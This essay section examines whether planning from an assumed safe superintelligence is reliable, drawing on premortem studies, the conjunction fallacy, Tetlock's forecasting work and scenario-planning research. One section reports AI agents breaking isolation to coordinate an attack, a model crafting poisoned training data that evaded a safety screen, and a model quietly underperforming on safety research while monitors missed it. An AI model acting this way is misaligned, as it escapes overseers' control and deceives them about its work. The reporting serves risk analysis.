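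## How reliable it is to plan from an imagined success

Chapman thinks that people who can't imagine a good future are less likely to get one. Nobody seems to have tested whether people prepare better for superintelligence by first supposing that it has been built safely, and nobody could yet judge which preparations were better. But researchers have run experiments on the effects of treating an outcome as settled, telling a detailed story about it, daydreaming about it or using it to choose an investment. Some of these experiments support the method, and others show how it could mislead people.

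### Supposing that it has already happened

In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. Those who took it as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons for it. The psychologist Gary Klein later cited this as a 30 percent improvement in people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the original researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons. Their result suggests that assuming success helps people produce more ideas, but someone still has to discard the bad ones.

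The experiment also applies better to backcasting than to reasoning forward. Its participants explained how an event had come about, as the five researchers did in their 2022 success stories. Amodei and Bostrom ask what happens after the event, and someone who can think of more causes for an event may not be better at foreseeing its effects.

Klein used the finding to promote the premortem, in which team members imagine that their project has already failed and write down why. Collins describes two controlled studies of it. In the first, Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did.

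The second study is more relevant to people who write about AI, because it used experienced professionals and judged the quality of their answers. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams did a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible. Those teams were also better at spotting the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. There is no past superintelligence project to check answers against, so a panel could judge whether a risk sounded plausible but not whether it was real.

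Both studies asked people to imagine failure. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, compared this with imagining success in three studies and a pilot, which had 2,345 participants in all. Participants made predictions about basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing were less confident than those who imagined succeeding, but they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Neither exercise made people more likely to try to improve their results.

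These participants were predicting small personal outcomes, so we can infer little about AI policy from the size of the effects. But AI planners could easily fall into the same habit of blaming outsiders. An AI company imagining a bad future after success might describe reckless rivals and foolish politicians but leave out its own board's role.

### Ten likely steps

A success scenario usually includes many details, and each one makes it less likely to come true as written. But people often judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with 115 people attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade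 Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations. The invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimates were 0.47 percent for both events and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone.

The effect seems to depend on the details explaining one another. In another problem, 58 percent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and another man's age, only 29 percent made the equivalent mistake.

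A more charitable reading of the forecasters' answers is that the mention of Poland reminded them of a real danger the other group had overlooked. In that case the story gave them useful information, and the group without it was too confident. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

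This evidence applies to AI better than most, because many of the forecasters had used scenarios in their work and the events were political ones with plausible causes. *Plan A* and *AI 2027* also consist largely of chains of events in which each event gives a reason for the next. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the same experiment, warns that futurists could produce future histories that are detailed, persuasive and very unlikely.

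Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. For the whole story to have even odds, each step would need a chance of about 93 percent. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|
| The steps are independent and all ten must happen | 11% |
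| One step is the success assumption, so the author takes it as given | 13% |
| When a step fails, something else does the same job half the time | 35% |
| A conclusion needs only two of the ten steps | 64% |
| All the steps happen together or not at all | 80% |

Assuming that superintelligent AI is built safely makes a ten-step prediction only slightly more reliable, because it removes the doubt about one step and leaves the other nine uncertain. Drawing conclusions that depend on few steps helps much more. For example, if we assume only that AI does most paid work and has owners, we can conclude that income will go to those owners unless a law redirects it. Predicting that a citizen's dividend will reach $1 million by 2035 requires assuming a treaty, a particular growth rate, a tax that works and several other things.

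Tversky and Kahneman also note that people tend to overestimate the chance that a plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, compared with an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. An author can describe the success in one story but would need many stories to cover the failure, and no single one of them would seem worth worrying about.

### When more imagination makes forecasts worse

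Writing several scenarios, the usual remedy for believing too much in one, can also go wrong, as the political psychologist Philip Tetlock found. Around the time that Quebec was considering independence, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. He then split the possible outcomes into many smaller ones, involving election results, referendums, economic downturns and how bitter the dispute became.

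The experts' first probability estimates added up to 1, as they should. After the exercise, the estimates for all the branches added up to 1.58 on average. The total was 2.09 among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are normally better forecasters than those with one big theory. According to Econlib (2006), the exercise also led people to raise their estimates for events that didn't happen, and Tetlock ran a similar exercise on Japan's economy.

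Scaling the numbers back so that they add up to 1 is not enough. In an invented example, a fox first gives Canada a 0.80 chance of staying whole and a 0.20 chance of breaking up. After imagining many ways it could break up, the fox gives these a total of 1.19, and gives staying whole 0.90. Scaled down, the chance of a break-up is now 0.57, almost three times the original estimate, although the fox has learned nothing new about Canada. In Tetlock's exercise, branching followed by this kind of adjustment left the foxes no more accurate than everyone else.

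This is a serious warning for any group that attaches odds to its scenarios, because open-minded people who know their subject are the people one would want to write about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project gives ranges for how likely each of its plans is to happen. The midpoints for its five main plans add up to about 90 percent, which is reassuring because it leaves some room for everything else. But the odds for each plan could still be wrong even if the total is right, so it would be better still to publish the odds that the authors gave before they wrote the stories.

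Tetlock's result matters less to people who use scenarios only to find problems. A team that imagines twenty ways aligned AI could help someone seize power may come to overestimate how likely a coup is. But it may also find three weaknesses that are easy to fix, and it doesn't need to know the exact odds of a coup to fix them.

### Daydreams and effort

Some people write about a good future with AI to inspire others to work for it. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rudolf and Florence argue that people who think only about catastrophe may help to bring it about. Their example is Sam Altman, who said he became interested in AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on its dangers. They add that AI systems learn how AI behaves partly from what people write about it.

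Experiments on daydreaming give some reason for doubt. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, ran four with American students:

- **Shoes.** Of 164 women, half imagined how wonderful they would look in high heels, and half went on to question whether it would be so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, fell by about 1.7 points in the first group and hardly changed in the second.
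- **An essay prize.** Fifty students imagined either winning $200 for an essay they were about to write, or things not going so well. Those who imagined winning felt less energetic.
- **The week ahead.** Forty-nine students imagined either an ideal week or simply the coming week. A week later, those who had imagined an ideal one reported getting less out of it.
- **Thirst.** Eighty students imagined academic success or a drink, and some of them were thirsty. The fantasy drained more energy when it was about the need that was more pressing at the time.

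The effects were small. The third experiment was the only one to follow people after they left the laboratory, and it lost nine participants. Six of the nine came from the group that had imagined an ideal week, so the comparison may not be fair.

The students were also in a very different situation from an AI policy group. They imagined their own success for a few minutes, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse spend nearly all of their paper on what could go wrong. The findings are probably more relevant to readers of *Letter from Utopia*, or of an essay in which AI cures nearly everything, because enjoying a vivid account of a world without cancer may make them feel that the work is nearly over.

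The problem seems to be fantasizing about success rather than expecting it. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) studied graduates looking for jobs, students with a crush, students facing an exam and patients having hip replacements. People who thought success was likely tended to try harder and do better, while those who had pleasant fantasies about it tended to do worse.

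One remedy is to think about the desired future and then about the present obstacles to it. Oettingen, Mayer and Sevincer (2009) found that this gives people energy to commit to a goal when they expect to succeed. Because commitment depends on expectations, the exercise may also lead pessimists to give up. Giving up is a sensible response to a poor chance of winning an essay prize, but less sensible when the goal is to avoid a dictatorship.

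### What scenarios do to decisions

Companies and governments have used scenarios for decades, with little evidence that they work. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that evidence of their effect on executives' judgment is almost nonexistent and that the few experiments reached conflicting conclusions.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2017) reports three field experiments that are closer to real planning than the student experiments. Experts judged long-range investments before and after considering them in different scenarios. Their view of an investment improved if it was useful in the scenario they were using and worsened if it wasn't. Using several scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall.

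Scenarios are supposed to shape what readers prioritise, but this also gives whoever chooses the scenario a lot of influence. A reader who knows only *Plan A* will probably favour spending on equipment for inspecting data centres, because the whole plan depends on it. A reader who knows only *Machines of Loving Grace* may prefer to spend the money on clinical trials, though neither reader has learned how likely either future is.

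There is some evidence that using more scenarios helps. According to the summary of a related thesis, *Influencing managerial cognition and decisions using scenarios for long-range planning*, experts were more likely to choose flexible strategies after seeing several scenarios. A flexible strategy also makes sense for superintelligence, because nobody knows which company or country will build it first. But it isn't always possible, because some of the bargains that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend work only if both sides make firm commitments early.

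### Success by which route?

Even a perfectly rational author would face another difficulty, because "success" could describe many different situations. For example, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began their scenarios of advanced AI with 25 factors and chose nine that were as independent as possible, each framed as a yes-or-no question. One is whether there is a reliable method of making AI share its developer's goals, even once people can no longer judge its work. Others are whether one developer is at least a year ahead, whether powerful models are free for anyone to download, and whether at least 20 countries have agreed to restrict development.

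Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. Assuming only that alignment works leaves 256. The researchers then discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

A statement that holds across all 256 combinations is likely to be vague, such as "people should prevent abuses of power". More specific statements usually depend on the route. Spreading data centres across several democracies may prevent a monopoly if one government is far ahead, but it does little if a dozen countries already have superintelligence. Only a few useful conclusions, such as that land will stay scarce, hold on nearly every route.

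The route matters for another reason, which is easier to miss. An author who grants success often leaves the rest of the world as it is now, with the same hasty companies and distracted politicians. But if success is more likely in a careful world, then learning that it has happened should change one's view of everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that governments and companies will be careful, in which case alignment succeeds 60 percent of the time. If they are reckless, it succeeds 10 percent of the time. The chance of success is then

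(0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.25

Careful worlds account for 0.18 of the 0.25 probability of success, or 72 percent. Someone planning for success should therefore expect careful institutions more often than not, although they are unlikely today. Careful institutions would make some preparations less necessary and others more realistic, such as a treaty that only careful governments would sign.

Suppose 70 percent of possible worlds are reckless and the rest are careful. If alignment is so easy that it succeeds 90 percent of the time in both, then 70 percent of successes also happen in reckless worlds, and we learn nothing from success about how careful people are. An author who assumes success without saying how hard it was leaves out something that affects nearly all the advice that follows.

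### How far today's systems are from the assumption

The formula for the value of preparing implies that if success is unlikely, raising its chance may do more good than preparing for it. Events in 2026 suggest that nobody should treat alignment as nearly finished. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In October, Anthropic researchers showed that Claude, when instructed to, could write training data that passed a safety screen but still made another model misaligned.

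OpenAI's November report on its GPT-6 Astra model matters most for planning from an imagined success. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16 percent when they were framed as research on making AI more capable. It did not disclose that its work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Several routes to success depend on AI doing much of the alignment research, so this kind of failure could prevent the success that the method assumes.

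These results concern present systems, and two of the three come from companies that looked for the problem and published what they found. They make it hard to defend a plan that is useful only if alignment succeeds, though they don't show that it will fail. A scheme for sharing out galaxies is such a plan, whereas a law on who may command military AI, for example, would be useful whether or not alignment succeeds.

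### Does planning for it make it seem inevitable?

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones building it, and that the story makes them look indispensable. He says governments then write rules for hypothetical systems while labour protections and limits on surveillance fall behind. His examples are mostly about catastrophe, but a story of success could have the same effect, because people who assume that superintelligence is certain to come and will probably be wonderful are left to discuss only how to divide the proceeds.

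A plan can be conditional, so planning for success with superintelligence doesn't require anyone to build it or want it. Governments write plans for wars they hope to avoid, and the 2025 treaty proposal assumes success for the sake of argument, only to strengthen its case for delay.

This is a good answer to the logical version of the objection, but readers don't always remember the "if". Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who imagine or explain an event come to think it more likely, and a ninety-page story can do this far more strongly than one sentence about Poland. Scenario writers could reduce the effect by including at least one equally detailed scenario in which people decide not to build superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations' nine factors allow for this, since one is an international agreement to restrict development.

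O'Sullivan's complaint about neglected workers is much stronger against preparations that do nothing until superintelligence arrives than against those that would help in any case. For instance, a limit on how far companies can automate decisions without human review would also protect warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already dictates.

### A contest with a happy ending in the rules

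In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran a contest to get people to imagine success more carefully. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of the world in 2045. Entrants had to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years, technology was advancing fast, and the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power. They also had to assume that there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and that the future looked bright.

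Each entry needed a year-by-year timeline from 2022, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to a set of questions about how the world worked, and a piece of original art or other media. Entrants had to explain in the timeline how people had reached this future, which many success stories leave out. They also had to describe in the short stories what it was like to live there, which Alexander thought *Deep Utopia* lacked.

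The judges picked 20 finalists, and the institute published their worlds for public comment. The worlds differed a good deal, even though everyone started from the same conditions. One of the prizewinners, *Peace Through Prophecy*, gave a large role to new ways of making public decisions, including prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. This variety is perhaps the most useful result, because it shows how little the conditions determined about the worlds.

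The rules also required every world to turn out well, so no entrant could conclude that the conditions were incompatible, for example that three rival powers with AGI would not stay at peace for long. And judges who reward plausible, coherent detail may be rewarding what misled the forecasters in Istanbul. A second round could help with both problems if different entrants took each winning world, kept its AI aligned, and described the most likely way for that world to go wrong by 2055. Since the timelines cover 2023 to 2026, somebody could now score those years.

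### A premortem for success

A group that wants to plan from success could adapt Klein's premortem. In an ordinary premortem, members suppose that the project has failed and explain why. Here they would suppose that the project worked and AI has done what its operators intended for ten years, but most people wish it had never been built, and they would explain that instead. Before anyone starts writing, the group should record which route to success it has in mind and how likely it thinks that route is. Members then write down their reasons separately, because people often keep quiet about a weakness that a colleague would rather not discuss. In one of Klein's cases, a previously silent member of a military software team revealed during the premortem that the team's algorithms wouldn't run properly on the laptops used in the field.

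Suppose the group is designing a public wealth fund that holds shares in AI companies. Its members might write that the stock market crashed, that a hostile government raided the fund, or that a rival country's AI took most of the business. Gandhi's results suggest that people will think of outside causes like these first, so the group could require everyone to give at least one reason in the fund's own design. Someone may then point out that the board was free to raise the public's share and never did, or that most people who lost their jobs lived abroad and were not eligible.

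The group can then repeat the exercise for another route. If a government project builds the first superintelligence, there may be no company shares for the fund to hold, and the dividend would be close to zero just as wages collapsed. A law that gave people a claim on the income from the AI, whoever owned it, would work in both cases. It would be harder to draft, and the group would also have to work out how that law might fail.
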